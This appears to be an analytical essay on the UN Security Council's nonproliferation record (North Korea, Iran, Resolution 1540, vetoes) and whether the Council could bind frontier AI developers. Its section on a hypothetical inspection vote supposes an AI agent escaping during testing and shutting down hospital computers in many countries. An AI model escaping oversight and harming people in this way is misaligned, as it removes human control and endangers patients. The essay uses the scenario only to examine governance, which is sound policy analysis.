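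### North Korea's refusal

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, three years after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five days after the test, the Council found "a clear threat to international peace and security" and unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. The Council demanded that North Korea conduct no more tests, abandon its nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. It also banned trade with the country in heavy weapons and related supplies, and exports of luxury goods to it. The North Korean ambassador rejected the resolution and walked out of the chamber.

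The Council unanimously adopted nine more resolutions that imposed or tightened sanctions on North Korea. The first measures mainly targeted weapons and the people who traded in them. By 2017 the Council was trying to cut off much of the country's foreign income. It banned exports of North Korean coal, iron, seafood and textiles. Resolution 2397 of December 2017 capped deliveries of refined oil products to the country at 500,000 barrels a year and gave other countries two years to send North Korean workers home.

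No inspectors entered North Korea under these resolutions. IAEA staff returned in 2007 under an agreement North Korea had reached with five other governments in separate talks, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009. Since then the agency has relied largely on satellite images. From 2009 a UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions from outside the country.

The sanctions severely damaged North Korea's economy, and China's recorded imports from the country fell by almost 90% in 2018. They did not stop the weapons programme. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by September 2017 and developed missiles with the range to reach the United States. The Council was able to do heavy economic damage without the government's consent, but it could not disarm the country that way.

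### India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests

A country without a veto does not automatically face sanctions. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and neither was a permanent member or a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 6 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests and demanded that both countries stop testing, but imposed no sanctions. The resolution also called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and missiles that could carry such weapons, and urged both countries to join the treaty without conditions.

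Both governments rejected the resolution. Neither has tested a nuclear weapon since, but neither joined the treaty, and each built an arsenal that independent estimates put at well over 150 warheads. The Council had not acted under Chapter VII and never followed the resolution with sanctions. The United States imposed its own sanctions but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 1981, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the Council had also called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but Israel never fully did.

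The permanent members were in an especially awkward position when they asked India and Pakistan to give up nuclear weapons, because they were keeping their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and those countries are the five permanent members. Neither India nor North Korea had a veto, so the difference in their treatment came from the permanent members' interests.

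### Vetoes cast for other governments

A government without a veto may have an ally that will use one on its behalf. The table shows how Russia, sometimes with China, used its veto in disputes over Syria, North Korea and Iran.

| Date | What the draft would have done | For, against, abstaining | Veto | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Imposed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria | 9, 3, 3 | Russia, China | No sanctions |
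| 24 October 2017 | Extended the Syrian investigation for a year | 11, 2, 2 | Russia | Mandate still due to end in November |
| 16 November 2017 | Extended the investigation for a year | 11, 2, 2 | Russia | No extension |
| 17 November 2017 | Extended the investigation for 30 days | 12, 2, 1 | Russia | Investigation closed |
| 26 May 2022 | Tightened sanctions on North Korea after missile launches | 13, 2, 0 | China, Russia | Earlier sanctions unchanged |
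| 28 March 2024 | Extended the North Korea expert panel for a year | 13, 1, 1 | Russia | Panel closed at the end of April |
| 17 September 2026 | Extended the Iran expert panel for a year | 11, 2, 2 | Russia, China | Panel remained empty |

One of Russia's reasons for closing the Syrian investigation was that the team had blamed the government for the Khan Shaykhun attack without visiting the town. The investigators had judged the journey too dangerous. In May 2022 China and Russia argued that more sanctions would not bring North Korea back to negotiations. This was the Council's first open split over sanctions on the country since 2006. In 2017 both had voted for Resolution 2397, in which the Council said it would further restrict North Korea's oil if the country launched another long-range missile.

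By March 2024 Russia had a more direct interest in the matter. Western governments accused it of buying North Korean missiles and shells for its war in Ukraine, in breach of sanctions it had voted for, and the UN panel was investigating. After the vetoes of September 2026, the American representative accused some members of blocking expert panels that might implicate them or their partners, as reported in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). She was speaking for a rival, but her accusation fits the sequence of events in the North Korean case.

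The vetoes ended the monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea, but they could not end the sanctions themselves. An expert panel has a fixed term, so it ends if a permanent member vetoes its renewal. The sanctions have no expiry date and stay in force unless the Council votes to lift them, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

The United States has likewise cast dozens of vetoes on Israel's behalf, though mostly on subjects other than nonproliferation. It might also veto binding measures against AI developers in Canada, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, because several of those governments are close to Washington.

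### Iran and North Korea in late 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Before the attack, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Since the attack, the agency has not been able to establish what happened to this material.

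Two months after the attack, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback mechanism in Resolution 2231, which they say restored the earlier UN sanctions. Russia and China reject the procedure and say the sanctions ended permanently when the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. The National reported that Council members disagree about whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force. The committee meant to supervise them has no chair and cannot operate, and Russia and China rejected eight candidates for its expert panel in April 2026.

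In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. France, which held the presidency, arranged a briefing on the sanctions committee. Russia and China opposed the briefing (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*) but could not veto the agenda, because it was a procedural matter. The agenda passed by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions (Tehran Times, *End of the ‘unipolar order’*). A week later the American draft on the expert panel received the same vote count, but Russia and China vetoed it.

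At a Council meeting in October, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By 19 November his inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed in 2025. Their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

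Iran blames the halt in full inspections on the attacks and the threat of more. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026. Arab News says the new war had hit some nuclear sites, while Cyprus Mail reports no major strikes on them since 2025. Iran also argues that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would see what inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. The argument is convenient for a government with uranium to account for, but the risk would seriously worry any country in that position. Russia and China joined Iran in saying that full inspections could resume only after the hostilities and threats ended and Iran received guarantees against further attack, according to a joint statement reported in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

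The Council's sanctions on North Korea are less disputed in law. On 13 November 2026 the UN updated an entry on the sanctions list, according to a notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). The committee that manages the list works by consensus, so it can still make small decisions that Russia and China accept.

Eleven governments, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024, which has replaced part of the lost UN monitoring. Its latest report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (MSMT, 2026), covers North Korean workers in Russia, Africa, China and other parts of Asia. The Council had banned such employment in two 2017 resolutions, which the members recall in their *Joint Statement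 on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). The team notified 35 countries so that they could reply before it published the report.

The team draws on information from its members and on public sources, and acknowledges that it cannot independently verify every media report it uses. Russia and China had experts on the old UN panel but are not on the new team, so they can dismiss its findings more easily. On 28 October the eleven governments and the European Union urged all UN members, especially the Council's permanent members, to apply the sanctions fully, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026). North Korea's foreign ministry replied three days later that sanctions would "never work", as quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea calls U.S.-led sanctions push a 'strategic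 failure'*.

### Resolution 1540 and duties for every state

On 28 April 2004 the Council took a different approach to proliferation by imposing duties on every government. Lawyers call this Council legislation, because the rules are general and have no end date. The Council had legislated this way once before, in a resolution on terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* states that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", but does not name a country. A legal briefing from Chatham House, a research institute in London, traces the wording to a 1992 Council declaration and explains that the finding allowed members to act under Chapter VII and make the rules binding.

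The first duty is not to give any support to non-state actors trying to obtain or use these weapons. Governments must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, moving or using them, and from helping or financing others to do so. The most laborious duty concerns materials and equipment, which each government must account for and physically protect. It must also police its borders, control exports, including their financing and transport, and set penalties for breaches of its export laws.

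The Council left much of the detail to governments. It required "appropriate effective" measures but did not define them, and it only recommended that countries keep national lists of controlled goods. Its members knew that some countries lacked the laws, money or staff to comply, and they invited other countries to help.

The resolution defines non-state actors as people or organisations "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This covers a scientist who secretly sells warhead designs, but not a government laboratory that makes warheads for the American, Russian or Chinese armed forces. The definition would be just as important in an AI version of the resolution, since private companies build most frontier models.

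The resolution does not require the permanent members to reduce or even declare their arsenals. The Council specified that nothing in it alters rights and obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the chemical and biological weapons conventions, so the five kept their recognised status as nuclear powers and their existing obligation under the treaty to negotiate on disarmament. The Council only encouraged governments to carry out the disarmament treaties they had already signed. The permanent members did accept the duties to secure materials and control exports, but they already had extensive laws on both, so countries without such laws had more to do.

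The permanent members also controlled the drafting. President George W. Bush asked for a resolution in September 2003, and the United States sent a draft to the other four in December. The five discussed it for months before the elected members or the public saw it, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. China had language on intercepting ships removed. Pakistan, then an elected member, objected to the Council acting as a world legislature. Two months earlier, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, the kind of trade the sponsors wanted to stop. Pakistan voted for the final text, which passed unanimously.

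A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors the implementation of Resolution 1540. The Council first set up the committee for two years and has repeatedly renewed it, most recently until 30 November 2032, as reported in WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022). The Council asked governments for a first report within six months. By November 2025, more than twenty-one years later, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent one, according to a UN briefing.

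These figures are better evidence of reporting than of compliance, because governments write the reports themselves and may include measures they only plan to take. An earlier UN statement gave a total of 539 reports by August 2025, which leaves 354 follow-up reports after subtracting the first 185. Only two governments sent additional information in the latest reporting period. The committee can ask for details and arrange help, but it cannot punish a government that does nothing.

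### Refusing cooperation without a veto

Iraq, Syria, Iran and North Korea each obstructed inspectors at some point. None of them had a veto, so they could not block the Council's decisions even when they rejected its demands. North Korea is the clearest case, because the Council adopted ten binding sanctions resolutions against it without its consent. Its case therefore shows the effect of lacking a veto separately from the effect of consent, which the Ebola cases could not.

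What happened after the vote depended more on whether the target government consented to inspections. Inspectors removed weapons from Iraq and Syria, and limited Iran's programme for a few years, when those governments let them in. In North Korea they had no access, and the arsenal grew. The permanent members chose not to impose sanctions on India and Pakistan, although neither country had a veto.

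The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. If it tried to order inspections of AI developers in the United States or China, either government could refuse to admit the inspectors, as North Korea did, but it could also veto the order.

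## The view that the veto rules out action against the leading developers

The simplest view of the Council's role is that it can do nothing about frontier AI that the United States or China opposes. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The Council can impose coercive measures, such as sanctions or compulsory inspections, only by a decision under Chapter VII of the Charter.
2. A permanent member can defeat any such decision by voting against it.
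3. The leading frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, which are both permanent members.
4. The Council therefore cannot bind either country's frontier AI developers against that country's will.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only to the Council. Governments can still impose export controls and sanctions on their own authority. The conclusion also depends on what governments want rather than what companies want, so the United States could vote for a measure that an American developer opposed.

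Published work on AI and the Council tends to make only part of this argument. The Geneva Graduate Institute, writing about military AI, describes a stalemate among the five permanent members. Security Council Report (2026) names divisions among them as an obstacle to work on AI and cyber operations. Both describe political disagreement, which could exist without a veto. In the review essay *Silicon Sovereigns*, the Singapore-based law professor Chesterman (2025) sees "no appetite" for an AI agency as elaborate as the IAEA, but his reasons do not depend on the Council's voting rule.

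Writers on older weapons agreements come closer to this view. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA relies on the Council for enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on it even more, because the convention has no inspectors and directs complaints about violations to the Council. During the negotiations, a proposal that the permanent members give up their veto over investigations failed. Several governments have since called the procedure unfair because any of the five can block a complaint against itself.

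### Vetoes over a permanent member's own conduct

Permanent members have repeatedly vetoed draft resolutions about their own actions. The vote totals for 1956 are lower because, according to the United Nations, the Council had eleven members until 1965 and needed only seven votes to pass a resolution.

| Date | What the draft would have done | For, against, abstaining | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 1956 | Called on Israel to leave Egypt and on all UN members not to use force there | 7, 2, 2 | Britain, France |
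| 4 November 1956 | Called on the Soviet Union to withdraw its forces from Hungary | 9, 1, 0 (Yugoslavia did not vote) | Soviet Union |
| 31 July and 28 October 1986 | Called on the United States to comply with a World Court judgment for Nicaragua | 11, 1, 3 both times | United States |
| 15 March 2014 | Declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid | 13, 1, 1 | Russia |
| 25 February 2022 | Deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine and demanded withdrawal | 11, 1, 3 | Russia |
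| 30 September 2022 | Condemned Russia's referendums in four occupied Ukrainian regions | 10, 1, 4 | Russia |
| 24 April 2024 | Called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit | 13, 1, 1 | Russia |

None of these drafts would have imposed sanctions on a permanent member. Most were requests that a government stop doing something or declarations that the Council would not accept the result. In February 2022 the sponsors dropped a reference to Chapter VII and changed "condemns" to "deplores" to win more votes, but Russia vetoed the draft anyway. The numbered argument covers only coercive measures, so it understates how much the permanent members have been willing to block.

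The American draft on Suez named Israel, which had invaded Egypt the day before. Britain and France had secretly planned the attack with Israel, and on the day of the vote they gave Israel and Egypt an ultimatum as a pretext for joining in. The draft would have asked Britain and France to stay out. They vetoed it, along with a shorter Soviet draft that evening, and began bombing Egypt the next day.

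In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines in the country's waters. Article 94 of the UN Charter allows a country that wins a case to appeal to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the request. If a future AI treaty sent disputes to the same court, a permanent member that lost could block enforcement in the same way.

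China cast none of the vetoes in the table, but it has used its veto to protect its own interests. In January 1997 it vetoed sending military observers to Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and allowed the mission ten days later. In 1999 it used its veto to end a UN mission in Macedonia shortly after that country had recognised Taiwan. A government that vetoed peacekeeping missions over Taiwan would be unlikely to let the Council order inspections of its leading AI companies.

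### Nuclear weapons in outer space

The April 2024 vote is the closest of these cases to frontier AI, because the complaint concerned a technology that a permanent member was allegedly still developing. In February the United States accused Russia of working on a way to attack satellites with nuclear weapons, but published little of the intelligence behind the claim. President Vladimir Putin called the accusation "unfounded". Both countries are parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but does not ban developing them on the ground.

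The United States and Japan circulated a draft resolution on 14 March. It affirmed the treaty's ban and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction specifically for use in orbit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024). Arab News' *Russia vetoes a UN resolution* (2024) reported that the sponsors also wanted states to accept the need to verify compliance. The sponsors did not single out Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Should Affirm Support for Outer Space Treaty Despite Russian Veto*. Russia could have accepted the text without admitting anything or letting in inspectors.

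China and Russia objected to the fourth version on 11 April, after two rounds of meetings. Russia wanted the Council to urge governments to keep weapons of every kind out of space and to negotiate a binding treaty banning them there. The United States had opposed such a treaty for years. It argued that many satellites have both civilian and military uses, which makes it hard to define a space weapon or to check that a country has none. The sponsors offered a paragraph on the need for further measures, including legally binding ones with provisions for verification, but this did not satisfy Russia.

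On 24 April the Council voted first on an amendment containing Russia's wording, which China supported. Seven members voted for it, seven against and Switzerland abstained, leaving it two votes short. The Council then voted on the draft itself, and Russia vetoed it. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, had called the draft "absurd and politicized", according to PBS's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on preventing nuclear arms race in space*. Japan's ambassador stressed that 65 countries had co-sponsored the draft (Yamazaki, 2024, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki*). The next day the American national security adviser repeated the accusation about the satellite, the Arms Control Association reported.

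Russia then proposed its own resolution, which reused much of the American and Japanese text and added the call to keep all weapons out of space. The UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation* (2024), the record of the meeting on 20 May, shows that this draft also failed by seven votes to seven, with the same members on each side. Malta's representative complained that Russia had first told the Council to leave the subject alone and had then brought its own resolution on it. The American representative, Robert Wood, argued that Russia would not have vetoed the April draft if it did not intend to put nuclear weapons in space. Nebenzia replied that his text contained the same ban and went further.

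Wood's inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Russia and China had been proposing a treaty against all space weapons since 2008, and in October 2023 a General Assembly committee had approved a paragraph identical to Russia's amendment by 122 votes to 49. Russia could therefore defend its veto by pointing to a position that most governments shared. If a draft on frontier AI reached a vote, the United States or China could use the same tactic. China could insist that the text also cover American military AI, for example, and veto the narrower version when the United States refused.

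### The duty to abstain

The Charter's rule against judging one's own case should have prevented at least one of these vetoes. As Security Council Report explains, Article 27(3) applies to permanent and elected members alike, but it requires a member to abstain only from decisions on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party. The 2014 draft resolution on Crimea dealt with peaceful settlement and referred to a "dispute", but Russia voted and no member objected.

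The rule stops at Chapter VI because of a bargain the great powers made before the Charter existed. British and American negotiators argued that no country should be a judge in its own cause. The Soviet Union wanted no limits on the veto. They agreed that a party to a dispute would abstain when the Council was trying to settle it peacefully, usually through recommendations. Each kept its veto over enforcement, including sanctions or war against itself.

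Members sometimes followed the rule in the early years. Britain abstained eleven times in 1947 on drafts and amendments about its dispute with Egypt. India abstained six times on votes about its conflict with Pakistan, and Pakistan did the same once it had a seat. In 1960 Argentina did not take part in a vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. Security Council Report counts this as the last abstention under the rule and wrote in 2014 that the practice seemed to have disappeared "under a tacit agreement".

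Governments have avoided the rule mainly by denying that it applied. A member can say that the Council is considering a "situation", a looser term than "dispute", or that the member itself is only an interested observer. When several members challenged France's 1976 veto over the island of Mayotte, the Council's president replied that they should have objected before the vote. The World Court has said that the Council must first decide that a dispute exists and who the parties are. A permanent member could probably veto that decision too. Some lawyers argue that it could not, because such a veto would keep the rule from ever binding a permanent member, but the Council has never voted on the question.

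Some states and scholars think the rule still matters. Australia and Ukraine both asked the Council to take it seriously in October 2014, according to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, and Norway said after the vote of 25 February 2022 that Russia should have abstained. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, links the rule's renewed importance to the invasion of Ukraine. *Vetoes and the UN Charter* (2022) argues more broadly that permanent members get all their powers from the Charter and must therefore use the veto in good faith and in line with the Charter's purposes. It also considers how the World Court might come to rule on this.

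Unlike the duty to abstain, that broader argument would apply to Chapter VII. But even after a favourable ruling, somebody would have to disregard a permanent member's negative vote and declare the resolution adopted. The other four permanent members would know that the Council could later disregard their negative votes too.

### A vote on inspecting an AI laboratory

Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing and shuts down hospital computers in a dozen countries. The developer refuses to release its records, and its government declines to force it to. Several elected members of the Council draft a resolution that finds a threat to the peace. Under Chapter VII, the resolution would require the government to admit a UN team to the laboratory within two weeks and give the team access to records, staff and the model.

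Twelve members support the draft, two abstain and the laboratory's own government votes against. The third and fourth rows of the table cover a hypothetical case in which Canada holds an elected seat.

| Where the laboratory is | For, against, abstaining | Who votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12, 1, 2 | United States | Fails |
| China | 12, 1, 2 | China | Fails |
| Canada | 12, 1, 2 | Canada | Passes, and Canada must admit the team |
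| Canada, with American protection | 11, 2, 2 | Canada, United States | Fails |

The first three votes have the same totals, and the result depends only on which state cast the dissenting vote. The last row follows the pattern of Russia's vetoes on behalf of Syria and North Korea. In the third row, Canada could still refuse to open the laboratory, but the Council could then impose sanctions.

The sponsors might try to avoid an American or Chinese veto by redrafting the resolution under Chapter VI. They would describe the matter as a dispute between the host government and the countries whose hospitals had lost their computers, and propose an investigation. The host would then have a duty to abstain, and if it did, the draft would pass by twelve votes to none. In practice, the United States or China would deny that there was a dispute and vote against. Even if the draft passed, it would only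 be a request for cooperation and would not force anyone to let investigators in. The sponsors therefore could not invoke the duty to abstain for a decision that compelled entry.

The nearest real case came in November 2022, when Russia claimed that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia proposed that all fifteen members of the UN Security Council form a commission to investigate within four weeks. It cited the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties promise to cooperate with any investigation that the Council starts. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained.

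The proposal had so little support that it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations*, a chapter published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that members did not find Russia's evidence convincing. Both Russia, the accuser, and the United States, the accused, took part in the vote. A complaint about an AI laboratory would probably also come from a rival of the country concerned, and other members would have to judge technical evidence that few of them could check. Its sponsors might not get the nine votes they would need even without a veto.

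### Political costs, outside inquiries and self-restraint

Critics of this view point out that a veto can harm the standing of the government that casts it. That government must publicly oppose a text that most other members support, and since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto. In the space case, Russia vetoed a draft with 65 sponsors, and even China did not vote with it. Wood told the Council that the veto required members to be "sceptical" of what Russia said afterwards. A country that wanted to sell its AI systems abroad might worry about a similar loss of trust.

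How much this matters depends on who is willing to apply pressure. After the Suez vetoes, the United States refused to support the falling British pound, and Britain and France had withdrawn their troops by the end of December 1956. No country had similar leverage over the Soviet Union, which crushed the Hungarian uprising and kept forces in the country until 1991. Russia likewise stayed in Ukraine after its vetoes. The United States and China are each less exposed to such pressure than Britain was, though China still buys advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from abroad. A permanent member can also avoid much of the embarrassment of a veto by making its opposition clear in private and so keeping a draft from reaching a vote, as the long delay over COVID-19 showed. Those who stress the political consequences of a veto accept that it is legally effective, and claim only that a government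 may sometimes decide not to use it.

A veto doesn't prevent debate, but any of the five permanent members can block an investigation, because Council members generally treat the decision to open one as a matter of substance. Inquiries avoid this mainly when a body other than the Council runs them. In 1986, for example, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that any of them could call a consultative meeting and ask for specialised help without risking a Council veto, according to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Russia used that procedure in September 2022 before turning to the Council. Eighty-nine countries attended the meeting but could not agree on a conclusion.

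An inquiry into Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 got further. A missile shot the aircraft down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Within days the Council unanimously demanded that the armed groups in the area give investigators access to the crash site. A year later eleven members voted for a Chapter VII draft resolution to create an international tribunal and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it. A team led by the Netherlands continued the investigation without the Council, and in November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder. None of them has served a sentence for the murders, because the court could not make Russia hand anyone over.

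Investigators in that case could work on wreckage outside Russia. After an AI accident, they could examine the damaged computers in any country that let them in, and perhaps trace the attack to a developer. To learn why the system behaved as it did, they would probably need the model and the developer's internal records, which its government could withhold. The Secretary-General can investigate alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons without a Council vote, but has no such mandate for AI. Outside inquiries could therefore establish responsibility and help victims seek compensation, even if the host government refused access to the laboratory.

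The most practically promising reply is that a government may restrain its own companies because it fears the same accidents as everyone else. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. No Council resolution required this. However, he gave up fairly little, because the United States had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little military use for biological ones. American and Chinese leaders regard frontier AI as far more valuable.

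Chesterman notes that most governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. China is a partial exception. Since August 2023 it has required developers to submit some public AI services for security assessments, largely to control the content users see. These rules do restrain developers, but they serve the government's own priorities, which may not include reducing the risks that other countries worry about most.

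Voluntary restraint does not refute the numbered argument, which concerns only measures imposed against a government's will. It does show that leading developers can face binding rules without a Council decision. But the government that makes those rules can also withdraw them on its own. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after returning to office in January 2025.

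## The view that the Council can act when the permanent members agree

A Council resolution is harder to undo than national AI rules, which a government can revoke on its own, as Trump did. Repealing a resolution takes another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. Governments that want lasting rules for frontier AI therefore have a reason to seek Council resolutions that both the United States and China would accept.

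On this view the veto is useful. If nine governments could order inspections of American or Chinese laboratories, the country concerned would probably refuse, and the Council would have to back down or confront a nuclear power. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia. The sanctions left out oil, largely because Britain and France feared a war with Italy, and Italy conquered Ethiopia anyway. Because of the veto, the Council rarely adopts measures that a great power would resist, and the great powers at least acquiesce in those it does adopt. China, for example, voted for the 2017 sanctions on North Korea, and its trade with the country then fell steeply. Such support can fade, as Russia's later dealings with North Korea suggest.

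Even when the five permanent members agree, any seven elected members can defeat a resolution by withholding their votes. But the Council can act quickly when the permanent members want something badly. It unanimously adopted its binding resolution on terrorist financing on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington.

### Terrorists and criminals as a common concern

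All five permanent members have reason to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo underground. It had also tried to make biological weapons, but failed for technical reasons. A capable AI model might supply the expertise that such a group lacks. No permanent member would gain from that, because an epidemic could reach its own population.

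The shared interest is weaker for cybercrime. Western governments accuse Russia of tolerating criminal gangs that attack companies abroad, and several governments use hackers whose links to the state they can deny. A rule against sheltering hackers might therefore deprive some of the five permanent members of a useful tool, while they would give up very little under a rule against helping terrorists with pathogens.

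According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that talks with China could cover both dangers: uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

### France and Britain at the September 2026 meeting

When France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, it argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses, the Center on International Cooperation reported. This is close to the reasoning behind Resolution 1540. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* gave a different reason, asking whether interacting algorithms might one day "trigger a war".

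The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and argued that governments should regulate AI as they had regulated the atom, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. He also warned that the most advanced models had developed capabilities nobody had anticipated, as quoted in Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*.

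The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, put more weight on what governments should do at home. In his speech, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said governments should make sure frontier models are rigorously tested, learn enough about AI companies to assess what they are doing, and strengthen cyber defences and critical infrastructure against misuse. He argued that governments "cannot outsource to private companies" their first duty, to protect people.

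Miliband wanted a single set of global principles and standards. He pointed to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and did not ask the Council for a resolution.

France also continued its work outside the Council. In late October Barrot called for common rules and mechanisms to ensure compliance, according to elbalad.news' *وزير الخارجية الفرنسي*. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and online, according to The Tribune's *AI poses real risks to collective security*. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed a text committing developers to disclose known risks and plan ways to shut models down. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The two permanent members that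 had argued most openly for Council attention thus took their next steps in other forums.

### The proposals of Bengio, Altman and Amodei

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made the clearest case to the Council that its members share a common interest. He described a threat "that none of its members would choose, that none can contain alone", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology.

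Some of their proposals would require more of governments than others. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* reported that he also wanted independent evaluations, licences for the most advanced systems and legal liability for developers. Licensing is the most demanding of these ideas because it would let a government stop a company from releasing a model.

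Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He also proposed fast systems for reporting incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share newly discovered weaknesses. He added that the standards should not entrench established companies. This caveat deserves attention because OpenAI is one of those companies, and detailed testing rules could well burden its smaller rivals more.

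Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed cooperation in three areas:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- evaluation and verification systems, so that governments could assess frontier models and check one another's commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with notification of incidents that matter for global security

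Amodei also offered to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic and compared their access to a food inspector's. FrenchWeb pointed out that he did not say who would appoint them or who could enforce their conclusions.

The biological weapons ban is the proposal most likely to win the votes of all five permanent members, but it would also change the least. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits its members from developing such weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 already requires every government to outlaw their manufacture by non-state actors. A terrorist who used an AI model to make a pathogen would break those laws even if they didn't mention AI. A new agreement would add something important only if it also placed duties on the companies that supply AI models, such as testing whether the models give dangerous help.

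The American and Chinese replies showed how much the two governments might agree on. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wanted international work to focus on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and opposed a global regulator. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Both positions allow for exchanging warnings about incidents, which the two governments agreed to do two days later.

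### The US–China understanding on AI incidents

The understanding grew out of Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. The White House announced the results on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and China's State Council did so a day later.

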